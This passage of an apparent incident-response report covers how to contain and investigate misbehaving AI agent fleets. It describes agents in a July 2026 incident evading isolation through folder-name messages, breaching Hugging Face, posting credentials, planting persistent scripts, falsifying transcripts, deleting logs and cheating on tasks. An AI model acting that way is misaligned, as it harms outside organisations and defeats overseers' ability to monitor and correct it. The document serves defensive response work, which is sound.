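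*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. An operator puts a cache in front of it that answers 90% of requests, so the service can take 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. Requests time out, and users' software sends them again, which adds to the load. Repairing the cache may not help, because a cache that comes back empty has to be refilled from the overloaded database.

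Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures of this kind, though some reports had too little detail for them to be sure. Repeated requests kept more than half of the failures going. Engineers recovered by directly reducing the load in over 55% of cases, and often had to fix the trigger too. In an Amazon outage in April 2011 that lasted almost 67 hours, engineers reversed a network change, cut the load and added capacity.

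A fleet with a shared memory can fail in the same way. Suppose the company in the mixed branch story goes back to the old version-control tool at noon. By then the memory contains hundreds of tips, and agents that follow one often add another to confirm it. If R is above 1, deletions keep rising even though the trigger is gone. The responders may then conclude that the faulty release did not cause the deletions, and reinstall it.

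The comparison with an overloaded server doesn't extend to the remedy. The server's backlog sits in queues, and engineers can often clear it by turning away requests for a while or restarting the machines. Pausing or restarting agents leaves the harmful tips in memory, so a fleet also needs a purge.

*Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simple model for predicting whether a system can get stuck like this, and *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulation for the same purpose. A company could try something similar with a copy of its agents' shared memory by planting a harmless tip, removing whatever prompted it, and counting how many agents still follow the tip a day later.

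### The order when both remedies are needed

When both causes are present, responders should stop writes to the store, then stop reads, change the model or remove the trigger, purge the store, and restart shared writing last. Suppose a better model takes 24 hours to deploy, about as long as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, and halves both μ and R. The table uses the same invented fleet and assumes the agents keep working throughout.

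| Order | Agents that misbehave during the 24-hour wait | Rate when the new model starts (agents an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the store, change the model, purge, reopen | 96 | 2 |
| Purge at once, leave the store open, change the model | About 336 | 8 |
| Leave the store open, change the model, then purge | 384 | 8 |

In the second row, responders purge the store but keep the same model. The rate falls to 4 cases an hour, but the model keeps producing new cases, which produce new entries, and within a day the rate is back at almost 16. Responders then have to purge again and lose a day of sound entries. In the third row, they replace the model but don't clean the store. Old entries and old agents had been causing 12 cases an hour. The new model halves that to 6 and adds 2 of its own, so the rate starts at 8, two and a half times the 3.2 it would settle at with a clean start.

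A real fleet of 1,000 would not reach 336 or 384, because the outbreak would slow as it ran out of agents. But in the mathematical model, old influence fades within hours, whereas a memory entry lasts until someone deletes it. With the new AI model, the rate could therefore stay at 8 an hour or rise, since models sometimes act on another model's stored goals more readily than on their own.

Purging the store after the old model has stopped, rather than before, also removes anything that model wrote there during the wait. The order would not matter if isolation were perfect, but isolation often leaks. OpenAI's agents, for example, passed messages through folder names. Waiting to purge adds little risk, because a harmful entry does no damage while the store is closed.

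Matsuoka's recovery plan for a fleet with hidden harmful instructions matches this order at the beginning and end. Responders first revoke credentials, turn off synchronisation and make shared storage read-only. Later they rebuild each store from protected sources and, after tests, gradually restore network and messaging access. He has them replace the model "if necessary" but doesn't say whether that should come before the purge, so his plan doesn't support either order for those two steps.

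The order needs adjusting when agents can't work without the store, as with a package cache, or when the new model is months away. Responders can then purge early, as long as they give the agents a read-only copy of the cleaned store. The old model will still misbehave on its own, 4 times an hour in the example, but it can't refill the store. When the shared cause is quick to remove, such as a tool release, responders can remove it while they are closing the store.

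Stopping writes comes first because it protects the later purge, though it may not prevent the most harm. With μ = 4 and R = 0.2, the fleet has 5 cases an hour, and cutting the channel prevents only one of them. Responders should still close the store then, but put most of their effort into the trigger or the model.

Reopening the store will raise the rate even if everything has gone well. In the example it rises from 2 to 3.2 an hour, because the new model still misbehaves occasionally and other agents can again read the results. That means about 77 cases a day instead of 48, an increase large enough to notice and easy to mistake for a failed purge. Under the formula, the rate should level off. If it keeps climbing, responders have missed a copy or the new model is more likely to follow other agents than they thought, and they should close the store again.

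## Should responders act before they know the cause?

Responders should nearly always stop the harm before they know its cause. Pausing agents or withdrawing their permissions works whichever diagnosis is right. Isolating a data store or rolling back a model depends on a particular diagnosis, so whether to do it early depends on how serious the harm is, how disruptive the remedy would be and how likely the diagnosis is to be right.

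### Why acting early pays

Agents can do a lot of damage while people investigate. According to OpenAI's timeline of the July 2026 attack, at 03:12 UTC on 11 July an agent built a data file designed to expose the settings of Hugging Face's servers. The file worked at 04:38, and by 05:04 agents had posted live credentials for Hugging Face's production systems on their message board. Agents had administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one system) less than 13 hours after they first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

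Engineers who run large websites reached the same conclusion long before there were agents. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter Google wrote for its site reliability engineers, tells them to resist the instinct to look for the root cause of a major outage and first get the system working as well as it can, just as a pilot flies the aeroplane before troubleshooting. If a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the whole system may be better than letting it continue.

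Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, argues that teams should judge themselves by how quickly they reduce harm, because building measures that work against many kinds of failure is much easier than speeding up diagnosis. Her argument applies at least as well to agents, since copies of one model behave so similarly that it can take hours to tell whether harmful behaviour spread between them or had a shared cause.

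### Why waiting sometimes pays

Containment also stops useful work, and CoSAI advises responders to consider how it will affect the business. It can destroy evidence too, for example by erasing a stopped agent's context. CoSAI therefore tells responders to make forensic copies before containing an incident, while Google tells staff to stop the damage first but preserve logs as they do so. The order matters little if copying takes seconds.

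An early remedy can also hide the cause. Mace describes engineers who move traffic away from a server where a new release is producing errors, then see the same errors half an hour later when the next server gets the release. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it rebuilt its package server in July 2026 and restarted the agents with the same impossible tasks.

### What each choice costs

In an example with invented figures, agents cause harm worth 10,000 an hour. Isolating their shared store costs 20,000 in lost work, and rolling back the model costs 50,000. Responders think contagion is 60% likely and a fault in the model 40% likely. Diagnosis takes four hours, and so does noticing that a remedy has failed. Only the remedy that matches the cause has any effect, and it stops the harm at once.

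In the table, H is the harm per hour, D the four-hour delay, I the cost of isolation, B the cost of the rollback and p the probability of contagion.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Harm of 10,000 an hour | Harm of 40,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate first, roll back if that fails | I + (1 − p)(HD + B) | 56,000 | 104,000 |
| Do both at once | I + B | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Diagnose first, then apply the right remedy | HD + pI + (1 − p)B | 72,000 | 192,000 |
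| Roll back first, isolate if that fails | B + p(HD + I) | 86,000 | 158,000 |

Isolating first costs 20,000 whatever the cause. In the 40% of cases where it fails, four hours of harm (40,000) and a rollback (50,000) add another 90,000, or 36,000 averaged over all cases.

The ranking changes when the harm is severe enough. Isolating and rolling back at once, instead of isolating first, avoids the four-hour wait when the model is at fault, which saves (1 − p)HD on average. But it wastes the rollback when the cause is contagion, which costs pB on average. Doing both at once is therefore cheaper when HD is above pB/(1 − p). Here that threshold is 75,000, or 18,750 per hour of delay.

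Diagnosing first avoids the loss from a useless isolation, (1 − p)I on average, but allows four more hours of harm when the cause is contagion, which adds pHD on average. Its expected loss is lower than that of isolating first only when HD is below (1 − p)I/p, which means H is below about 3,300 an hour. When H is between 3,300 and 18,750 an hour, isolating first is the best choice.

The cheapest first step also depends on how likely responders think contagion is. With harm of 10,000 an hour, isolating first is cheapest if that probability is above 44%, rolling back first is cheapest if it is below 33%, and doing both is cheapest in between.

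At this level of harm, diagnosing first isn't the best choice for any value of p. It beats isolating first only if HD < (1 − p)I/p, and it beats rolling back first only if HD < pB/(1 − p). Multiplying the two conditions gives (HD)² < IB. So diagnosing while the agents keep running can be the best choice only if the harm during the wait is less than the geometric mean of the two remedies' costs. Here that limit is about 31,600, or 7,900 an hour.

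### What the example leaves out

The example assumes a constant rate of harm, but contagion can grow. If the rate of harm doubles every hour under contagion, while a fault in the model still costs 10,000 an hour, four hours of contagion cost about 216,000 instead of 40,000. The cost of diagnosing first rises to about 178,000, and that of rolling back first to about 192,000. Isolating first still costs 56,000, because it stops the contagion before it can grow. Responders who fear fast growth therefore have a reason to isolate first, even if contagion is not much more likely than a common cause.

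A real rollback takes time. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, and a delay that long would add 96,000 in expected harm to each of the first three strategies (a 40% chance of 240,000). It would add more to rolling back first, because responders could not tell whether the rollback had worked until it was complete. The strategies would rank in the same order, but the expected harm would be much larger, which makes it more worthwhile to pause the agents during the rollback.

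Some remedies are cheap enough to try on a fairly weak suspicion. In the branch story, the company could go back to Monday's version-control tool for perhaps 2,000. If there is a 20% chance that the tool is at fault, trying this at once prevents 8,000 of harm on average (20% of 40,000) and wastes 1,600 (80% of 2,000). Responders can make the same comparison for any remedy they could add to the one they have already chosen.

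A short investigation can be worthwhile even when a long one is not. If responders knew the cause, the right remedy would cost 32,000 on average, which is 24,000 less than isolating first. Half an hour of investigation adds 5,000 in harm, so it is worthwhile if it has at least a 21% chance of finding the cause. If the harm is 40,000 an hour, half an hour adds 20,000 and the chance has to be at least 53%.

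### Measures that need no diagnosis

None of the four strategies includes pausing the agents while people investigate. If a pause stops all the harm and costs P an hour in lost work, pausing, diagnosing and applying the right remedy costs 4P + 32,000. This is cheaper than isolating first if P is below 6,000. If the harm is 40,000 an hour, the best alternative is to do both at once, and pausing is cheaper than that if P is below 9,500. Pausing is cheaper than diagnosing while the agents run whenever an hour's pause costs less than an hour's harm.

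A milder version is to cut write permissions, so that agents can still read, analyse and propose changes but can't delete a branch or add to the shared memory. A company can also drain the fleet by giving agents no new tasks and sending the work elsewhere.

| Measure | Harm it stops | Harm it can leave | Work it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agents | Everything the agents do themselves | Scripts, accounts and stolen credentials outside the fleet | All of it |
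| Cut write permissions | Damage to files and new entries in shared stores | Damage through permissions nobody thought of; leaks of data the agents can read | Tasks that end in a change |
| Drain the fleet | Misbehaviour on new tasks | Misbehaviour by agents finishing old tasks | New tasks, unless another system takes them |

Each of these measures can fail. In the July attack, an agent installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds. Pausing OpenAI's agents would have stopped them from sending new commands, but the script would have remained. Withdrawing permissions works only if responders know which ones matter, and OpenAI had missed the one that let agents create folders.

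Draining fails if the work moves to agents with the same weakness. If the trigger is in the tasks, moving them to a second fleet on the same model moves the trigger too. If the second fleet reads the same memory, it can pick up the same harmful tips. Sending the work to people or leaving it in the queue is safer.

Mace lists seven measures that work against many kinds of outage: rolling back the software, rolling back the data, doing less work, adding capacity, blocking a bad user or query, draining, and quarantining the faulty part. Not all of them carry over to a fleet of agents, since adding capacity would create more misbehaving agents. Rollback and quarantine are the two options in the worked example. Doing less work carries over well. For example, agents could be limited to proposing changes for people to approve.

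Mace concedes that even these measures need some diagnosis, because responders have to know what kind of failure they are facing. For a fleet, they probably need to know at least which action is doing the damage, so they can cut the right permission. If they don't know that, they have to pause the agents.

### Preparing to stop

These measures work only if a company has built them beforehand. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends a "Big Red Button", a simple action that undoes or stops whatever is going wrong, for everything a service depends on. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because an engineer unplugged their desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it. A fleet needs at least a button for pausing all its agents and another for each shared store.

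Teams also have to practise. Mace warns that people who improvise a reduced service during an outage always regret it, and that many teams find out only in an emergency that their rollback doesn't work. CoSAI suggests discussing a simulated incident every quarter and running drills to test containment and measure how long it takes.

Getting approval can delay a shutdown as much as technical obstacles can. In CoSAI's example division of responsibilities, an engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the legal and compliance team must be consulted. That is reasonable for a shutdown lasting days, but for a pause of an hour it would make more sense to authorise the person on call in advance and consult legal and compliance afterwards.

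Some incidents may move too fast for people to stop them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control, similar to the rules that halt trading on stock exchanges or shut down nuclear reactors. The argument is that accidental failures end when something breaks the connection between the systems involved, whereas a hostile AI would adapt to the response. The paper is about catastrophes, but its mildest measures (automatic kill switches, sandboxes and human checkpoints) also suit an ordinary fleet. In the branch example, the company could automatically withdraw the agents' permission to delete branches once they delete more than, say, 50 in an hour.

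The paper also argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know its side effects will be manageable. In the worked example, this corresponds to lowering P. A company that can fall back on people or older software for a day can pause its agents with less disruption, so it can act on weaker evidence.

### How outbreak investigators decide

Epidemiologists have dealt with this choice for much longer. *Investigating an Outbreak*, a training lesson from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists control measures eleventh among 13 steps for investigating an acute outbreak. It says that in practice, health officials usually introduce them as soon as they know the source and how the disease spreads, which may be early or late in the investigation. They verify the diagnosis near the start, partly because control measures are often specific to a disease.

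In the 1992 edition of the course, CDC included a table that ranks the priority of investigation and control by whether investigators know the source and route of transmission, and whether they know the germ or toxin responsible. The last column here adds an equivalent from the branch story.

| Source and route | Germ or toxin | Investigation | Control | Equivalent in a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
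| Known | Known | Low priority | High priority | Agents are following a known tip in the shared memory |
| Known | Unknown | High priority | High priority | Only agents that read the shared memory misbehave, but nobody has found the entry |
| Unknown | Known | High priority | Low priority | Responders have a copy of the harmful tip but don't know how agents are getting it |
| Unknown | Unknown | High priority | Low priority | Agents are deleting branches and nobody knows why |

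In a disease outbreak, the source and route of infection matter more for control than the identity of the germ. Officials can close a contaminated well without knowing what is in it, and a company can shut off its agents' shared memory without knowing which entry is harmful. Responders should therefore investigate how the behaviour reaches the agents before looking for its exact cause.

The last two rows apply less well to AI fleets. Control has low priority in those rows because officials have nothing specific to act on and can rarely stop a whole population from moving around while they look for a cause. A company can pause its whole fleet in minutes, so it can contain the harm before it knows the route. The table is a better guide to choosing remedies than to deciding whether to pause.

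Outbreak investigators don't always wait to confirm the cause either. *Ten Steps of a Field Investigation*, a summary of outbreak practice, allows preliminary control measures based on early information, though full measures typically follow once investigators have confirmed their hypotheses. Investigation can also be part of control. CDC's *Defining Field Epidemiology* describes how epidemiologists used rapid field investigations to prevent further transmission after a case of Ebola reached Nigeria in July 2014. Similarly, tracing which agents have read a harmful entry both tests for contagion and identifies which agents to reset.

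### Using containment as a test

Responders can learn the cause from the containment if they treat some agents differently from others. In the branch example, the company could restart all 1,000 agents with fresh contexts and divide them at random into four groups of 250. In two groups, each agent gets a private, empty memory store, while the other two groups keep a copy of the shared memory. Within each pair, one group runs the old model and the other runs a new one.

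The table shows the share of agents that try to delete a branch when they meet a name clash, under four possible causes. The numbers are invented, and agents with no cause to misbehave are assumed never to do so.

| Group | Contagion only | Fault in the model only | Contagion and model fault | Faulty tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory, old model | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Private stores, old model | 0% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
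| Shared memory, new model | 0–30% | 0% | 0–30% | 30% |
| Private stores, new model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The group with the old model and private stores is the most informative. Its agents stop misbehaving if contagion was the only cause and carry on as before if the model was the only cause. The group with the new model and shared memory is less informative about the original cause, because the new model may be better or worse at ignoring tips. If no group improves, the cause is probably something all four still share, such as the tool.

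This design fits Google's advice on testing. Google says an ideal test has mutually exclusive alternatives, so that one result rules out a whole set of explanations. It also warns about confounding factors and side effects that change later results. Random assignment deals with confounding by preventing agents that started before midnight from all ending up in one group. Restarting every group at the same moment deals with one important side effect, the lull that follows any restart.

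To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from a to b, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)² agents that meet a clash. Detecting a fall from 30% to 10% takes 59 such agents per group. If 40% of agents meet a clash in a morning, a group of 250 provides 100, which is more than enough. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% takes 290, more than a group of that size can provide in one morning.

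The formula also assumes that agents act independently, but agents that share a memory don't. One early tip could influence the whole group, so 100 agents reading one memory may provide little more evidence than a handful would. It is better to split each shared-memory group into several small fleets, each with its own copy of the memory, and compare results between fleets.

Testing remedies on live agents is expensive if the harm continues during the test. Suppose the company in the cost example isolates half its agents and rolls back the model for the other half. If costs scale with the number of agents, the two half-remedies cost 35,000, and extending the successful one to the rest of the fleet costs another 16,000 on average. Half the harm continues during the test, adding 5,000 an hour. The total is 51,000 plus 5,000 an hour, which is cheaper than isolating first only if the test gives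 an answer within an hour. If the harm costs 40,000 an hour, the test has to finish in about 57 minutes to be cheaper than applying both remedies to the whole fleet at once. Comparing two halves side by side should be quicker than waiting to notice that a remedy has failed, but it may still take more than an hour.

### When withholding a remedy is too dangerous

The company can avoid most of this damage by containing the harm in every group and varying only the remedy. It would make the delete command act on disposable copies of the branches, and count how often agents try to use it. Every group is then protected, including the one that keeps the old model and the shared memory. Agents may still waste time or produce bad work during the test, but the test no longer destroys anything.

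Responders should not leave any agent able to cause irreversible harm, or to harm people outside the company who have not agreed to the risk. The July 2026 attack involved both kinds of harm, since the agents were taking credentials and private data from another organisation. Leaving some of them connected to see whether they behaved better would have been indefensible, however useful the result. Google's advice on corrupted data similarly suggests that freezing everything may be better than experimenting if the damage may be unrecoverable.

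Withholding a remedy from a comparison group is also unsafe when its agents can reach the treated ones. The untreated agents might write tips that the others read, or find a path that nobody has closed, which would spread the harm and ruin the comparison. If responders can't be confident that the groups are separate, they should run the test on a small copy of the fleet with no access to real systems.

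Agents working with harmless copies may notice that the branches are not real, or react differently when a command does nothing. If a command fails, a persistent agent may look for a way around it, which would add behaviour that was not part of the original incident. Making the command appear to succeed avoids this, but responders should check the transcripts for signs that agents realised the setup was fake.

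### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In its August 2026 report on the incident, OpenAI set a rule for responding to the most severe alerts from its monitoring system. The system pages the responsible teams at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. They may also end the experiment immediately. OpenAI is building a system that would terminate an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the alert within a short period.

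The rule places the burden of proof on those who want to continue. On 27 June, for example, responders traced an alert to an evaluation and let it run. The new rule would have required them to pause it because the scanning they had found was real, even though they thought they understood the cause.

Thirty minutes is short compared with the July response, when OpenAI took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the evaluation, but agents can advance an attack in that time. On 11 July, agents posted credentials for other agents to use only 26 minutes after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's settings. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something, so the activity could continue for an hour after detection without anyone breaking the rule. The rule therefore works best when the alert comes well before the serious harm.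 OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate with knowledge of the attack.

The rule can require a pause even when a real problem is unlikely. An extra hour of pausing is justified when r × H is greater than P, where r is the probability that the problem is real, H is the hourly harm if it is, and P is the hourly loss from pausing. Teams that still can't rule out a problem after half an hour may think it only 5% likely. They should then keep the pause if the hourly harm would be more than 20 times the hourly loss from pausing. Such a ratio is plausible for one evaluation of a model with dangerous skills, where a pause delays some research and a breach damages another company. It is less plausible for a fleet that serves customers all day and can do only limited damage.

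False alarms do harm only when staff can't clear them in time to prevent an unnecessary pause. If 20,000 agents produce one false alarm per 1,000 agents, staff have 20 to check. If they can clear nine in ten within half an hour, only two lead to an unnecessary pause. A monitoring system that showed what triggered each alert would help staff clear false alarms faster, so fewer would lead to a pause even if the system raised just as many.

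Deciding how much to pause is harder, because the rule covers "the relevant activity", which could mean one agent, one evaluation or every agent on the same model. In July about 1,200 agents from many runs used the same board, so pausing only the run that triggered an alert would have left most of them working. The pause has to cover every agent that shares a channel with the flagged one if the behaviour may have spread between agents, and every copy of the model that can do similar damage if the model may be at fault.

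OpenAI's shutdowns in July show how far a broad pause can reach. It cut outbound network access for all the workloads in its research containers, whether or not they were related to the attack. After withdrawing the research model, it did not automatically allow even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations to resume. It has since decided workload by workload whether to restart models, with restrictions on their networks and prompts and extra monitoring.

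This was easier for OpenAI than it would be for most companies, because only a small number of its staff used the research model, none of its customers did, and the incident did not affect its products. A company whose customers depend on the affected agents would lose revenue and trust from the first hour, and would be more tempted to argue that an alert was probably false. It could keep the 30-minute limit but start with a less disruptive step, withdrawing write permissions from every agent that shares a channel with the flagged one. It would then pause those agents only if the harm continued or nobody could tell which permission mattered.

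## What evidence must be saved before the store is purged and the model replaced?

The remedies for an incident destroy much of the evidence about its cause. In the branch example, suppose the company ends all its agents at noon, empties their shared memory and goes back to Monday's version-control tool. The deletions stop, but the only remaining evidence is a list of 900 deletions with their times, which is consistent with both a harmful tip and a faulty tool. To tell which was the cause, responders would need the agents' contexts or a record of which agents had read the memory, to check whether each agent had read a tip before its first deletion. Without either, the company may reinstall the faulty release a month later.

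### What each response destroys

| Response | What it destroys | What responders can no longer find out |
|---|---|---|
| End or reset an agent | Its context, temporary files and running scripts | What it had read before it misbehaved |
| Purge a store | The messages, their order and their authors | Who started the behaviour and who copied it |
| Restore a snapshot | Everything since the snapshot | The same, for that period |
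| Remove the trigger | The old input or tool release, unless someone keeps it | Whether it would set off the behaviour again |
| Change the prompt or harness | The exact earlier text and settings, unless someone keeps them | Whether the old version was at fault |
| Roll back or lock away the model | Access to the model that misbehaved | How often it misbehaves with nothing to copy |

Purging the message store and withdrawing the model together destroy the most evidence. Responders estimate how much of the misbehaviour was contagion by comparing how often the same model misbehaves with other agents' messages (p₁) and without them (p₀). They can't measure p₁ again once the messages are purged, and they can't measure either rate once they lose the model.

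Evidence also disappears if nobody does anything. Long-running agents replace their history with summaries, agents overwrite one another's notes, and servers delete old logs automatically.

### What to save, and in what order

Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227), advise system administrators to collect evidence in "order of volatility", starting with whatever vanishes fastest. The document is a "best current practice" of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards. Its example order for a typical computer is the processor's registers and cache, then the memory and the list of running programs, temporary files, the disk, logs on other machines, the network layout and archived backups.

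The table applies the same rule to a fleet. The exact order depends on the system, because some harnesses store each agent's context centrally as it works, while others keep it only in memory.

| Save | It disappears when | Diagnosis it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts of running agents | The agent ends, resets or summarises its history | Both: what the agent had read from others, and what its task and tools had told it |
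| Agents' working environments, with temporary files and running scripts | The environment restarts | Both: actions that the transcript doesn't record |
| Shared stores, with names, metadata and earlier versions | Agents overwrite entries, or responders purge them | Contagion: what agents passed on |
| Records of who read and wrote what, and when | The server deletes old logs | Contagion: who was exposed, and in what order |
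| The triggering inputs | The task queue moves on, or a web page changes | Common cause |
| Full transcripts of affected and unaffected agents | The retention period ends | Both: estimates of p₀ and p₁ |
| Each agent's prompt, harness, tool versions and sampling settings | Someone deploys a new version | Common cause |
| The exact model version | The developer withdraws it | Both: new runs with and without the messages |

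Sampling settings control how randomly the model picks its words. Because of that randomness, responders also have to keep the raw outputs, as CoSAI advises. Rerunning the model can show how often it misbehaves, but it can't recreate what a particular agent did during the incident.

The model can be saved last because its file stays on disk until someone deletes it. A company that rents its model has no file to copy, but it can ask the developer to keep the version available and preserve the server logs. It should run any tests it needs before the version is withdrawn. Developers should also save a list of the transcripts used in training. CoSAI recommends tracking this for users' inputs, and it matters just as much for agents' messages. Such a list would help show whether OpenAI's research model learned to use message boards in training.

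Evidence from the agents that behaved normally is the easiest to forget. Brezinski and Killalea say that evidence should cover the whole story, not just one perspective, and in a fleet the missing perspective is usually that of these agents.

Transcripts are rarely too large to save. According to METR, transcripts from the July 2026 attack often ran to many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At 5 million tokens each and about four characters per token, one transcript is 20 megabytes, and 30,000 of them are 600 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Working environments take far more space, so responders may have to save them only for the affected agents and a sample of the others.

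Analysing the evidence costs more than saving it. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts and the message board over six days. This fits another rule from Brezinski and Killalea, to collect first and analyse later when there isn't time for both.

### What the investigators of the July 2026 attack had

METR and the Redwood researcher had to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face from what OpenAI had saved. They had more evidence than most outside investigators get, including the agents' unedited reasoning, but still couldn't settle several questions about the cause.

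OpenAI's copy of the main message board contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million had names beginning with the two letters that agents used to mark messages. Of these, 1.05 million were pieces of 5,855 files that agents had split up to share, and about 63,000 were individual messages. Agents wrote the messages as folder names, so a backup that saved only file contents would have missed them.

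Based on a sample, METR believes that over 90% of the other 18.8 million entries came from agents trying to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, and that less than 5% looked like legitimate package downloads. These entries could be evidence of a common cause because they record what agents tried on their own. Responders who saved only the messages would have lost them.

OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that ran the package server. METR saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages. It thinks they are unlikely to have materially altered the copy, but it couldn't rule this out. A running record on a separate machine would have removed this doubt.

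METR had much less evidence from before the rebuild. It saw one transcript from before 6 July and no board activity from 26 June to 6 July. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so it may still have the messages that would show what the first board had in common with the second.

OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. METR tested the selection by choosing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could find the agents behind only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them to the selected transcripts.

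For the second selection, OpenAI used a simpler rule, searching for the name of the board, and found 1,196 transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. Early in an incident, responders don't know which signs of misbehaviour to search for, so it is safer to select transcripts by the agents' access to a channel than by what they did with it.

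Even the better selection leaves out agents that never touched the board, so p₀ for the attack remains unknown. OpenAI could probably have supplied a fairly good comparison group of agents that had the same task, model and budget but never found the board. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of 898 tasks, an average of more than 20 per task if the runs covered the whole benchmark. If none of 300 such agents had attacked Hugging Face, p₀ would almost certainly be below 1%.

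The saved transcripts are also incomplete. METR estimates that resets of the agents' working environments erased the record of 3–4% of their activity after they found the board, and some transcripts end too early. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent that had lost its history this way. Its later reasoning shows it was puzzled by messages it did not remember sending. The store had kept those messages, which filled a gap in the transcripts.

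The evidence to save includes the time of each action. The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and finished, but not when it took each action. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the exact times with the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, such as in a web server's reply, and estimated the rest by counting the steps in between.

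To check the method, METR hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the test overrepresents parts of a transcript where known times are close together, and the worst estimate was about nine hours out. The estimates are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack after one agent's success, but not which of two agents acted first if they were a few minutes apart or if either was working in a stretch with few known times.

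Exact times would have settled at least part of the doubt about one agent, which seemed to have falsified its records before the main board existed. If it did, it got the idea without a message to copy, which is evidence for a common cause. METR now thinks this finding is wrong, and that either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the agent hadn't falsified anything.

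Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR's search missed some cases, and changes made more carefully than the small tests it found would have been harder to see. Some agents also tried to delete the logs in their own environments, but METR found no sign that any agent had edited its past transcript, which OpenAI kept elsewhere. Brezinski and Killalea advise, as a general rule, against trusting the programs on a compromised machine. Responders need at least one record that the agents can't reach, such as the store's own log or a log of network traffic, to check the transcripts against.

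**The model.** OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators could not test how the model behaves with an impossible task and no message board. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. OpenAI's caution is understandable, since the model had just broken out of a test environment. The company kept the weights, so it could still run the test later in an environment with no network connection.

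There was too much text for people to read, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

CoSAI warns that AI tools for analysing evidence can themselves become targets, and suggests running them in isolated environments. Isolation is also needed when harmful behaviour has spread between agents, because the saved transcripts contain the messages that led other agents astray and could do the same to an AI analyst that reads them. The analyst should have no access to the fleet's stores, and a second analyst on an unrelated model should try to reproduce the important findings.

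### Copy first, then purge

Responders can save the store without delaying containment much if they follow a fixed order:

1. Block writes and deletions, using a login that no agent has held. Switch off automatic deletion of logs and old entries. Record the time, and how far the server's clock differs from UTC.
2. Freeze the affected agents and their working environments instead of ending them, then save both.
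3. Copy the whole store, including names, metadata, earlier versions and the access log. Many storage systems can take a snapshot in seconds.
4. Calculate a hash of each copy, and keep the hashes somewhere else. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code.
5. Put one copy where no agent can reach it. Make a second copy for analysis.
6. Open the second copy and check that the number of entries matches the store.
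7. Purge the store.

Freezing the environment matters as much as freezing the agent. METR found that a script started by one agent had posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's saved transcript ended. Brezinski and Killalea warn that disconnecting a compromised machine from the network can set off a hidden program that wipes the evidence. They wrote this about human attackers, but agents in July also left scripts that reacted to events, so it is safer to freeze the environment first and disconnect it immediately afterwards.

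Responders should copy each agent's context from the harness or the server rather than ask the agent to write it out. The agent may omit parts of it, and asking adds text to the context that responders are trying to preserve.

Ordinary copying can also destroy evidence. Many file systems record when each file was last opened, and some copying tools update that time. In a suspected contagion, this access time may be the only sign that an agent opened a harmful entry. Brezinski and Killalea advise against tools that change access times and recommend an exact copy of the whole disk.

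The hash proves only that a copy hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash. It can't show what happened in the store before then. A hash of OpenAI's copy of the board could not have shown what agents with administrator rights did on 19 July. To record that earlier activity, a company needs a log that agents can add to but not edit, on a machine that they can't control.

Responders should also keep a chain of custody, a record of who collected each item and when, who has handled it since, and where it was stored. It is mainly useful in court, but in a fleet it also helps to separate the agents' actions from the responders' actions. If three engineers are changing permissions and restarting servers at the same time, any of their changes may have caused a sudden drop in messages.

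### When the harm can't wait

Once the store is closed, the purge can wait, so saving evidence conflicts with safety mostly when agents are still running. If responders can freeze those agents, they lose only work by saving the evidence. If ending the agents is the only quick way to control them, and they are harming other people or doing something irreversible, responders should end them even though evidence will be lost.

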